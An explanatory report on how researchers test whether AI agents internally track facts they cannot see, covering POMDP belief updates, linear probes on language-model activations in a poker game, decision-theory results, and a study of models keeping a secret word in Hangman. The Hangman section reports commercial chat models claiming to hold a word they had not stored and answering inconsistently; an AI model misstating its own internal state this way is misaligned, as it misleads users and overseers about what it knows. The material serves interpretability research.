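# Whether AI agents internally represent hidden state that they never state

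## Hidden state, belief, probes and reports

An AI agent is a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Often it lacks a fact relevant to the choice. A card player cannot see the other hands, a robot may be unable to tell which of two identical corridors it is in, and a language model (a neural network that produces text) may be unable to tell whether a request comes from a real user or is part of a test. Researchers study whether such agents form an internal estimate of the missing fact, and how that estimate compares with what the agents say and do. They draw on decision theory, which defines what makes an estimate good, and on interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

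*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies language models playing an enlarged form of Kuhn poker, a simplified card game. Each of three players gets one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20, the players bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card among those who have not folded wins the pot. In one hand, the model holds a 4. Player 0 bets 15 chips and the other two call. In the second round, Player 0 checks, the model bets 5, the third player folds and Player 0 calls. Player 0 then checks again, and the model must move. The betting gives some evidence about Player 0's card but does not determine it.

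The researchers asked the model which card Player 0 was most likely to hold. They also recorded numbers that the model computes internally while it reads the hand, and trained a simple statistical model to predict the card from them. On hands not used in that training, the predictions from the internal numbers were right more often than the model's own answers. The internal numbers therefore contained information about the card that was missing from the model's answers.

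### Two meanings of "hidden state"

Papers on this subject use "hidden state" in two established senses. In work on decision making, it means a fact about the world that the agent cannot see. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) describes tasks where the agent has no access to part of the environment's state. *More Than Irrational* (2025), a paper on simulated agents with faulty memories, treats the agent's position and its target as the hidden state.

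In work on neural networks, "hidden state" also means a vector (a list of numbers) that the network computes on the way from input to output. "Hidden" means only that the vector is neither the input nor the output. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, use the term for the vector that serves as a network's memory, and Sobotka and colleagues use it for the vectors inside a language model.

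Asking whether a network's hidden states contain information about the world's hidden state is reasonable but confusing, because the question uses "hidden state" in two senses. This report therefore uses two other terms. *Unobserved state* means a fact about the agent's situation that its inputs do not give directly, such as Player 0's card. *Activations* means the vectors of numbers that a network computes while it processes its input.

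### Partially observable decision processes

The standard mathematical model of an agent with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, later brought methods for solving such problems from operations research into AI. A POMDP consists of:

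- a set of states, each a full description of how things might stand;
- a set of actions;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward for each action in each state;
- a set of observations, with a rule $O(o \mid s)$ that gives the probability of observation $o$ when the world is in state $s$.

Lambrechts and colleagues also list a starting distribution over states and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

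The agent never receives the state itself. It has a history: the observations so far and the actions it has taken. Its *belief* is the probability distribution over the possible states given that history, $b(s) = p(s \mid \text{history})$. This is a technical use of the word and implies nothing about consciousness. After each action $a$ and new observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one, $b'$:

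$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s')\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

*Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, describes the calculation as a prediction followed by a correction. The sum on the right is the prediction. For each new state, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways the action could lead there from the states the world might have been in. The correction multiplies each result by the probability of the new observation in that state. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

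Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of about 0.07, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.30. The agent would have noticed the goal, so the correction step sets square 3 to 0 and rescales the others, which gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the agent moves east again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent now has good reason to think it is in square 4, even though all the squares it has seen look the same.

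A best guess alone would not be enough to act on. In another example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors. One hides a tiger, and the agent loses 100 points if it opens that door; the other hides a prize worth 10. The agent can also listen, which loses it 1 point, and what it hears is correct 85% of the time. If it starts with no idea and hears the tiger on the left once, its belief in "left" is 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then bring $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ points on average, which is worse than listening again. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, its belief rises to about 0.97, and opening the same door would bring about 6.7 points on average. The best guess is "left" both times, but the best action changes from listening to opening the right-hand door. Over a long run of such choices, the optimal rule is to listen until the agent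 has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If its hearing is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five.

Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. The division works because a correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that bears on the present state. The state estimator must be given the transition and observation rules, and Lambrechts and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is usually infeasible when there are many states.

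### The T-maze

The T-maze, which Bakker used to test networks with memory, is a simpler example of why an agent needs it. The agent starts at one end of a corridor and must turn up or down at a junction at the other end. The goal is on only one side, and a cue at the start indicates which. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) gives a version in which each observation is four binary digits. Two of them identify the goal's side, but only in the first square. The other two indicate only whether the agent is in the corridor or at the junction. Every later corridor square therefore looks the same, whichever side the goal is on.

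In the version that Lambrechts and colleagues use, the cue is always right. Suppose instead that it is right 80% of the time, and that before the cue "up" and "down" are equally likely. If the cue points up, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{up} \mid \text{cue up}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

Several cues are easier to combine as odds. The odds begin at 1 to 1, and each "up" cue multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4. One "up" cue gives 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, and two give 16 to 1, or about 0.94. One cue each way brings the odds back to 1 to 1. Multiplying the odds this way works only if the cues are independent. If the second cue is a copy of the first, the belief should stay at 0.80.

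The agent then walks down the corridor. A blank square is equally likely whether the goal is up or down, so the correct belief stays at 0.80 from the second square to the fiftieth. But the agent's current input no longer reflects that belief. An agent that reacts only to what is in front of it will turn toward the goal half the time. To do better, it must carry information from the cue to the junction.

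How much an agent must remember depends on the task. With one cue and one turn, it only needs to remember "up", because it turns up whether its belief is 0.80 or 0.94. If another cue may appear along the way, the agent also needs the number, because a late "down" cue should lower a belief of 0.80 to 0.50 but a belief of 0.94 only to 0.80. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured what small networks remember when they learn to imitate an expert in mazes where the cue is reliable. Most kept exactly the information in the cue, though with a two-way cue, which is one bit, some kept up to half a bit more.

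Poor memory also changes the best behaviour. *More Than Irrational* simulated agents in a similar maze, where they had to go and look at an object to learn the way to the goal. An agent with perfect memory looked once and went straight there. With a 40% chance of losing its memory, the agent learned to look for longer, and with a 70% chance it learned to go back and check. An agent with no memory guessed without looking.

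### Activations and probes

A hand-built agent of the kind Kaelbling and colleagues describe stores its belief in a known place, where anyone can read it. A trained neural network has no component designated for storing a belief, and in most cases nobody has given it the rules for calculating one or told it to form one. If it has learned to track something like a belief, the evidence has to come from its activations.

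A recurrent network, the type that researchers usually train on mazes, combines a single vector with the latest input at each time step to produce the next vector. Lambrechts and colleagues note that this has the same form as the belief update, which also combines an old summary with one new observation. A language model instead divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of thousands of numbers for every token.

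A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from these activations while the network itself stays fixed. For the poker study, Sobotka and colleagues collected 2,000 hands with randomly dealt cards. For each hand, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose its move, and paired them with the opponent's true card. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ by a table of weights $\mathbf{W}$ and adds an offset $\mathbf{c}$. The result, $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{c}$, is a list of 20 scores, one per card, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the true card tends to get a high probability.

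They trained the probe on 65% of the hands and used another 15% to choose settings, including which layer to read. For the opponent's card, the best layer was 20 in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 60 in Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The researchers tested the probe on the remaining 20%, or 400 hands. They needed separate test hands because the probe has many more weights than there are training hands, so it could do well on the training hands by memorising them. They also compared the probe with random guessing and with always naming the most common card in the training data.

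The resulting probabilities are a *decoded belief*, meaning an estimate of an unobserved state that a probe or another reading tool extracts from activations. One such other tool is an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary text.

Even a good probe can be wrong, because the evidence may not determine the answer. In the T-maze with a single 80% cue, no method that relies on the agent's information can identify the correct side more than 80% of the time in the long run. A probe that scored 95% on new mazes would be a sign of a mistake in the experiment, such as the answer leaking into the input. A decoded belief of 0.80 for "up" is not an error when the goal turns out to be down. When researchers can calculate the exact belief, as in a small maze, they can compare the activations with it as well as with the true state.

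Sobotka and colleagues kept their main probes linear because a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading off what the model had already computed. Even a linear probe shows only that the information is available in the activations, not that the network uses it.

### Stated beliefs

A *stated belief* is the estimate an agent gives in words. Sometimes it appears unprompted in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many language models write before they answer, but more often researchers have to ask for it. Sobotka and colleagues showed the model the same poker hand, but instead of asking for a move, they asked which card Player 0 was most likely to hold and told the model to reply with only a number.

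Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers took the probabilities for the numbers 1 to 20 and scaled them to add up to one. These probabilities give more detail than the written answer, because a reply of "12" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.2 or 0.9. In other games, where the unknown was how often an opponent would choose each of two actions, they asked the model to write out the probabilities. The two methods may give different answers, so the result depends partly on which one is used.

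Sobotka and colleagues call the direct question a "verbal probe" and the trained predictor an "internal probe". Keeping "probe" for the trained predictor is clearer, because asking a question involves no training and no access to activations.

A *report gap* is the difference between the decoded belief and the stated belief about the same fact at the same moment. If the decoded belief in "up" is 0.80 and the agent says 50%, the gap is 0.30. In practice, the two beliefs are often measured at only approximately the same moment. In the poker study, the decoded belief came from a model about to make a move, and the stated belief came from a separate run in which the text ended with a question about the card. The comparison is also uneven because the probe was trained on 1,300 hands labeled with the answers, while the model answered the question without such training.

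### Comparing belief, report and action

The agent's action is the third thing to compare. The table shows four imaginary agents in the T-maze. Each has seen one "up" cue that is right 80% of the time, so the correct belief in "up" is 0.80.

| Decoded belief in "up" | Stated belief in "up" | Turn taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | up | All three agree |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | up | Report gap, good action |
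| 0.80 | 0.80 | down | Accurate report, poor action |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | up | The probe missed something |

Researchers first test whether the activations represent the fact at all by comparing the decoded belief with the true state or with the exact belief. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, as the last row shows. There, the agent has stated the correct figure, and its words come from its own computation, so the information must have been available to it somewhere. The probe may have read the wrong layer, or the information may be in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. The network may also have worked out the figure only when someone asked.

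An agent may represent a fact without acting on it. This can be measured by the *belief-action gap*, which is the value the agent loses when its action is not the best one under its decoded or stated belief. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, a correct turn earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.1. If the agent believes with probability 0.80 that up is correct, turning up earns 3.18 points on average and turning down earns 0.72. The agent in the third row turns down, so it loses 2.46 points on average.

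A good action is less informative. Turning up is the best choice for any belief above 0.50, so it does not show whether the agent's belief was 0.51 or 0.99, or whether the agent just guessed correctly. Researchers use *steering* to test more directly whether the agent uses the information. They add a vector to the activations during a run, for example one that moves the decoded belief from "up" towards "down", and check whether the agent now turns down. If it does, that direction in the activations can affect the choice. If the agent still turns up, the network may not be using the information, or it may be using another copy that the vector did not change.

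An agent can fail to report a fact by staying silent or by giving a wrong answer, and only a wrong answer can be measured as a report gap. During ordinary play, the poker prompt told the model to write only its move, so the model never named a card. The gap appeared only when the researchers asked about the card and the model gave a worse estimate than the probe did.

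## What theory says an agent must carry inside, and what it cannot

Knowing whether a capable agent must have beliefs helps researchers who look for them in a network's activations. Decision theory gives a partial answer. A correct belief is always enough for choosing well, and some agents can manage with much less, but an agent must keep certain distinctions to perform well. A separate result about secrets that an agent makes up itself shows a limit on what a chat model can carry from one message to the next.

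### Why the belief is enough

An agent that keeps its belief up to date can forget the rest of its history. Lambrechts and colleagues express this through the value of an action, meaning the largest total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. With $h$ for the history, $b_h$ for the belief calculated from it and $a$ for the action,

$$Q(h, a) = Q(b_h, a)$$

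The history affects the value only through the belief. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

The reason is the Markov property. The next reward and the next state depend only on the present state and the action, so the agent can calculate the expected reward by averaging over its belief. It can calculate the probability of each possible next observation in the same way. After the observation arrives, the agent can update its belief with Bayes' rule, using only the old belief, the action and the observation. It then has a new belief and still doesn't need the history, so the same argument applies to every later reward.

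In the T-maze with independent cues that are right 80% of the time, an agent that has seen "up" once and an agent that has seen "up", "down" and "up" both hold a belief of 0.80 that up is the correct turn. At the junction, choosing up is worth 3.18 points to both, and neither would gain by remembering how many cues it saw.

*Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits the result to Åström and describes a wider class of summaries that work equally well. Such a summary must preserve the information needed for control, and the agent must be able to update it using only its last action and the new observation. Both the complete history and the belief meet these conditions.

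### Why an agent may need less

Kaelbling and colleagues show that an agent may need to store very little. In the tiger problem, the agent should listen until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. To do this, it only needs to track its place in a row of five positions. It starts in the middle, moves one place toward the side each sound comes from, and opens the opposite door when it reaches an end. Kaelbling and colleagues call this kind of diagram a plan graph. The designer uses probabilities to work out the graph, but the agent following it stores only its current position.

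In this small example, someone who knows how reliable the agent's hearing is can still calculate the belief from the position. In general, though, one position in a plan graph stands for a range of beliefs that call for the same plan, so the exact belief is lost. The saving also isn't always large. If the agent's hearing is right only 65% of the time, the row needs eleven positions. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no general limit on how large the best plan graph can be for a problem of a given size.

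Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, describe a case where three numbers can replace the belief. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which will move an object to an uncertain point on a flat surface. The cost is the squared distance between that point and a goal $g$. For action $i$, let $m_i$ be the average landing point given the history, and $v_i$ the average squared distance of the landing point from the origin. The difference in expected cost between the two actions is

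$$\Delta_g = (v_0 - v_1) - 2\,g \cdot (m_0 - m_1)$$

Action 0 is better when this expression is negative. The first bracket is one number and the second is a pair of coordinates, so three numbers are enough to choose the better action for any goal. The average landing points alone are not enough, because squared distance also penalises actions with widely spread outcomes. In one of their simulations, the agent sees an object's position but not its orientation, and two mirror-image orientations fit the same observations. The agent can make the best choice available to it without working out which orientation is correct.

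Meng and colleagues also calculate how much the missing information costs. Let $\delta(s)$ be the difference in cost between the two actions in state $s$. The unavoidable loss is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,|\delta(s)| - \big|\mathbb{E}\,\delta(s)\big|\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average under the belief. In the T-maze, the correct turn is worth 4.1 points more than the wrong one. With a belief of 0.80, the formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(4.1 - 2.46) = 0.82$. That is the gap between the 4 points an agent would earn if it could see the goal and the 3.18 it can expect from the cue. A better network could not close it.

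If the same action is best in every state the agent considers possible, the agent loses nothing by not knowing which one it is in, so it has no practical reason to represent that fact. When a probe fails to find such a fact in the activations, we learn little about how capable the agent is.

### What good performance forces an agent to remember

The classical results show that an agent can act optimally by using a belief. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that they do not show it must use one. Nayebi instead starts from an agent's performance and proves what its memory must contain.

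The proof turns prediction into betting. After some history, the agent learns that a fixed series of actions will follow, and it bets on whether a particular observation will result. Its regret is the share of the best achievable success rate that it loses. Now take two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. After one of them, the event has a probability of at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma$, and after the other, at most $\tfrac{1}{2} - \gamma$. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it has to bet the same way after both, and it will do badly on at least one. Nayebi showed that

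$$\text{average regret} \;\geq\; q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

where $q$ is how often the evaluation presents such a pair, with a bet that separates the two histories, and the agent's memory fails to tell them apart.

In the T-maze, "up" has a probability of 0.80 at the junction after one cue and 0.20 after the other, so $\gamma$ is 0.30. An agent that always forgets the cue has a $q$ of 1, so the formula gives a regret of at least 0.375. This matches a direct calculation, in which the agent is right 50% of the time instead of 80%, losing three eighths of the achievable success. Any agent with a lower regret must remember something about the cue.

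The theorem covers only the distinctions that the bets test, and it is strongest where the correct bets are clear. It also allows memory to be any function of the history, including one stored in a format that a linear probe cannot read. The theorem therefore gives researchers a reason to expect decision-relevant information in a good agent's activations, but it does not guarantee that their tools will find it.

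A simple bet reveals little about how confident an agent is. Nayebi proved that even a perfect agent's yes-or-no bets do not, in general, determine the underlying probabilities. We can recover them if the agent must choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. An agent that prefers the event to a 75% lottery, but prefers an 85% lottery to the event, puts the event's probability between 75% and 85%. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $r$, the average squared error of the estimate is at most $2r + 1/(4K^2)$. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is about 0.05 or less.

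### A model of how the world changes

Another group of theorems concerns "world models". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that this term is surprisingly ambiguous, and that researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators, and models that predict how an environment will change. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use it in *General agents contain world models* to mean an approximation of the transition rule.

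A transition rule differs from a belief about the present state. In the row of four squares, the transition rule includes the 90% chance that a move east succeeds. The belief is the agent's estimate, after two moves, that it is in square 4 with probability 0.74. An agent could know the 90% figure exactly without knowing where it is, or know its square from a reliable position sensor without being able to predict where a move would take it.

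Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's choices determine the transition rule approximately if the following conditions hold:

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules do not change, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the full state and does not choose at random;
- the agent accepts goals as instructions, including sequences of up to $n$ subgoals and goals that offer alternatives;
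- for every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

The method asks the agent to choose between two incompatible predictions. Suppose an action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability 0.35, and the agent must try it 20 times. The agent succeeds if it presses button A first and then reaches $s'$ at most $k$ times, or if it presses button B first and then reaches $s'$ more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 6, the chance of reaching $s'$ at most $k$ times is 42%, so the best first move is B. When $k$ is 7, the chance is 60%, so the best first move is A. Someone who knows nothing about the environment can infer from this switch that the probability is roughly 6/20 to 7/20.

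If $p$ is the true probability, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and an agent that is optimal on goals of up to 51 steps, this comes to 0.10. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, it rises to 0.14. An agent's behavior on long goals is therefore very informative even when it often fails at them. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last condition, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

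The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues constructed such an agent that is optimal for all these goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. They also caution that the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, so it left open what an agent with a partial view would have to learn.

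In February 2026, Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is necessary for the method because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices carry no information. For $n$ tries of the action, which require goals of $2n+1$ steps, the error is at most

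$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With $p = 0.5$, 50 tries and $\delta = 0.2$, this is about 0.13.

Cifuentes proved that the same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks identical. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required tries without knowing where it is. Only its first move, the choice between the two buttons, requires any knowledge. The goals also refer to the real states, so the agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. An agent whose observations never vary could then be optimal without knowing anything about the transition rule. A penalty for taking too long might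 also invalidate the theorem.

The extension therefore uses an agent's choices to recover how the world changes, even though the agent need not track the world's present state. It offers no evidence that the agent has a belief about an opponent's card or the side of a maze. Nayebi's result about memory is more relevant to that question.

### Secrets that the agent invents

An opponent's card exists whether or not the agent thinks about it, and the opponent's bets provide evidence about it. But if the agent makes up a secret, there may be no evidence from which to work it out again. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, studied whether language models can keep such secrets. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses it letter by letter.

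Baldelli and colleagues define a *private state interactive task* as one in which the assistant privately chooses a secret at the start and then answers each message according to a fixed rule. In Hangman, the rule is to report whether the guessed letter is in the word, and where. They set two requirements:

- *Hidden-state consistency*: every answer must be the one that the rule gives for a single fixed secret. "Hidden state" here means the secret.
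- *Public underdetermination*: until the game's rules narrow the possibilities to one, the conversation must leave at least two secrets possible.

They proved that no *public-only chat agent* can guarantee both. Such an agent's replies depend only on the visible conversation and possibly some randomness. Suppose the conversation so far shows six blanks, which fit both "planet" and "jungle", and the player asks whether there is an A. The host must answer yes if the secret is "planet" and no if it is "jungle". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent's probability of answering yes is the same too. That probability cannot be both 1 and 0, so the agent will give a wrong answer at least some of the time for at least one of the two words.

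A language model computes its activations from the text it receives, and randomness enters when it picks each token. So if the model picks a word in its private reasoning and the system then deletes that reasoning, the next turn's activations contain no trace of the choice.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof compares two cases with the same conversation but different secrets, and it fails if that comparison is impossible. Baldelli and colleagues do not report the following analysis of the proof.

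Suppose the agent computes its secret from the player's opening message by a fixed procedure, such as using the message's length to pick a word from a list. It can repeat the calculation at every turn and get the same word, so its answers will be consistent, and under the game's rules the player still can't rule out other words. A given conversation always has the same secret, so the contradiction never arises. The procedure could also use the agent's own first reply. If the wording of that reply was random, the secret is random too, but the visible text now encodes it.

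An agent could also meet the consistency requirement without choosing a word, because the requirement is only that some fixed secret fit all the answers. It could make sure that every answer leaves at least one word possible, then name a word that fits at the end. The player would see no contradiction, but the agent would not have chosen a secret at the start, as the task demands.

Even with these exceptions, an agent that receives only the visible text cannot recover a choice that was random and left no trace in that text.

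### The forking test

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether a model had settled on a secret by copying conversations and continuing each copy differently. A simple program played four turns of Hangman against the model. In one copy, it then asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, it asked in turn about five candidates that fitted the conversation so far, including the revealed word. The model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the other four, and had not already given the word away in the conversation. In a second task with the same design, the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, and a medical student asked about symptoms.

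The researchers tested two sizes each of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 50 conversations per condition. Plain chat models received only the visible conversation. Four retrieval memories, existing systems that store and look up facts from a conversation, gave the model extra notes. Another condition kept all the model's private reasoning. The researchers' own design gave the model a short private note that a separate step updated after every turn. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model passed.

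| Task and model | Plain chat | Retrieval memories (range) | All reasoning kept | Private note, rewritten every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 0–6 | 94 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 6–14 | 82 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 2–6 | 94 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 2–8 | 98 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 0–4 | 66 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 2–50 | 54 | 96 |
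| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 8–20 | 16 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 6–28 | 82 | 56 |

For comparison, an agent that answered each of the five questions independently and said yes a fifth of the time would pass in about 8% of conversations. On Hangman, the plain models and the retrieval memories passed about as often. The retrieval memories had stored the rules and the guessed letters from the conversation, but not the word, which does not appear there. The private note usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning.

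The diagnosis results are less clear-cut. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that retrieval memories perform no better than plain chat, but one of them, Mem0, raised GPT-OSS 120B from 26% to 50%. The models' habits may explain part of this. When asked to reveal the illness, GPT-OSS 120B strongly favored sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. A model that picks the same illness every time can appear to remember its choice when it is only choosing again, much like an agent that computes its secret from the opening message. This is a conjecture that the scores alone cannot confirm. Private memory did not guarantee success either, since Qwen3 32B stayed below 20% on this task even with its reasoning or a private note, and it often gave the illness away in the conversation.

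On November 25, 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also tried short games with three commercial chat products: ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3, and Claude with Sonnet 4.5. All three played, but admitted when pressed that they had no stored word. Gemini's displayed reasoning summary showed that it chose "galaxy" in the first turn. When the player asked about the letter A, it reasoned from the word "jungle" instead and answered no.

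### Systems that keep their reasoning

Some newer systems do keep their reasoning between turns. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide that covers Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models, describes the older arrangement, in which Anthropic's API automatically ignores reasoning from previous turns. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude can now build on its earlier reasoning if the developer's program sends it back with the next message. An Anthropic support page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 among the models this feature applies to. On Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic also hides the text of the reasoning unless the developer asks for it.

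The theorem does not apply to a model that receives its old reasoning, because that model is no longer a public-only chat agent. Baldelli and colleagues tested a similar condition, in which they kept all the reasoning, and models passed in 82% to 98% of Hangman games. Whether a chat product can keep a secret therefore depends on the program around the model as well as on the model.

The poker model in the study by Sobotka and colleagues does not need memory outside the visible text. The bets remain in the text, so the model can estimate Player 0's card afresh at every turn. A chat model can recompute an inference in the same way, but it cannot preserve a random private choice without outside memory. If a probe finds no settled word in a plain chat model's activations halfway through a game of Hangman, the probe may be working correctly. In that case, the model's statement that it has a word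 in mind is false, but the model is not concealing another word.

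## Small networks trained where the hidden state is known

Nayebi's theorem shows that a capable agent's memory must keep certain distinctions, but not what form they take in a real network. Researchers have studied this in small artificial worlds whose rules they know, so they can calculate the correct belief about the hidden state at every step and compare it with the network's activations. The network is never given the rules or the correct belief, and is trained only with rewards for good actions or penalties for bad predictions.

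### Slot machines and blind navigation

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten tasks the network predicted the next observation, and in four it chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had newly drawn odds. The network's weights stayed fixed during an episode, so anything it learned about the odds had to be in its activations. If the machines either pay out or do not, an ideal player needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each machine.

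The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal players. To compare their internal states, Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to convert the ideal player's tallies into the recurrent network's activations, and another to do the reverse. The conversions were accurate on almost every task, but they were often about as accurate for untrained recurrent networks. The researchers suspect that a network with random weights still retains information about its inputs, from which a flexible converter can work out the tallies. If so, decoding a belief from a trained network is weak evidence unless the same method does worse on an untrained one.

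*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studied a harder kind of unobserved state, the layout of a house. The agents had to walk to a given point in a simulated house, sensing only their own position and heading. They reached the point 95% of the time in new houses. Agents without memory almost never did, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps. The agents had no collision sensor, yet a linear classifier could predict from their activations, with 98% accuracy, whether their last move had hit something. The researchers also decoded floor plans showing where the agent could walk.

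They then copied the memory of an agent that had finished its journey into a second blind agent and gave it the same journey. The second agent did far better than it would have without the copy. It also took shortcuts, skipping detours the first agent had made. The copied activations therefore held information about the house that another agent could use. The missing detours suggest that the memory had kept mainly what helped the agent reach the goal.

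### Measuring shared information during training

Lambrechts and colleagues directly tested whether networks that learn from reward come to track the belief in a POMDP. They trained the networks with Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the value $Q(h, a)$ of taking action $a$ after history $h$, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They compared five designs of recurrent cell, the component that updates the network's memory: the widely used LSTM and GRU, the simpler MGU, and two "bistable" cells, BRC and nBRC.

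The tasks were T-mazes with corridors of 50 or 100 squares and Mountain Hike, in which the agent tried to reach a summit using only a noisy reading of its altitude. In one maze, the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, so it could lose track of its position. A harder version of Mountain Hike also started the agent facing an unknown compass direction. The researchers calculated the belief exactly for the mazes. The mountain has infinitely many positions, so for Mountain Hike they used a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of possible positions and updates it after each observation.

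To compare the activations $\mathbf{h}$ with the belief $b$, they estimated the mutual information between them:

$$I(\mathbf{h}; b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\mathbf{h}, b)}{p(\mathbf{h})\,p(b)}\right]$$

This is zero if the activations and the belief are independent, and it grows as one becomes more informative about the other. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The probabilities in the formula are unknown, so the researchers trained a separate neural network $f$ to score pairs of activations and beliefs. Some pairs came from the same moment and others were random mismatches. For any scoring function,

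$$I(\mathbf{h}; b) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[f] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

Training $f$ raises the right-hand side towards the true value. Unlike a linear probe, this method can detect information stored in a complicated format.

Shared information and reward rose together during training, and cell designs that earned less reward usually had less shared information. The table gives the correlation between shared information and reward.

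| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Information in the best agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 squares | 0.82 | 0.64 | At least 5 bits |
| T-maze, 100 squares | 0.53 | 0.67 | At least 5 bits |
| T-maze, 50 squares, random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 | At least 4.5 bits |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | Clearly above the rest on average |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 | Reward rose sharply between 2.5 and 4.5 bits |

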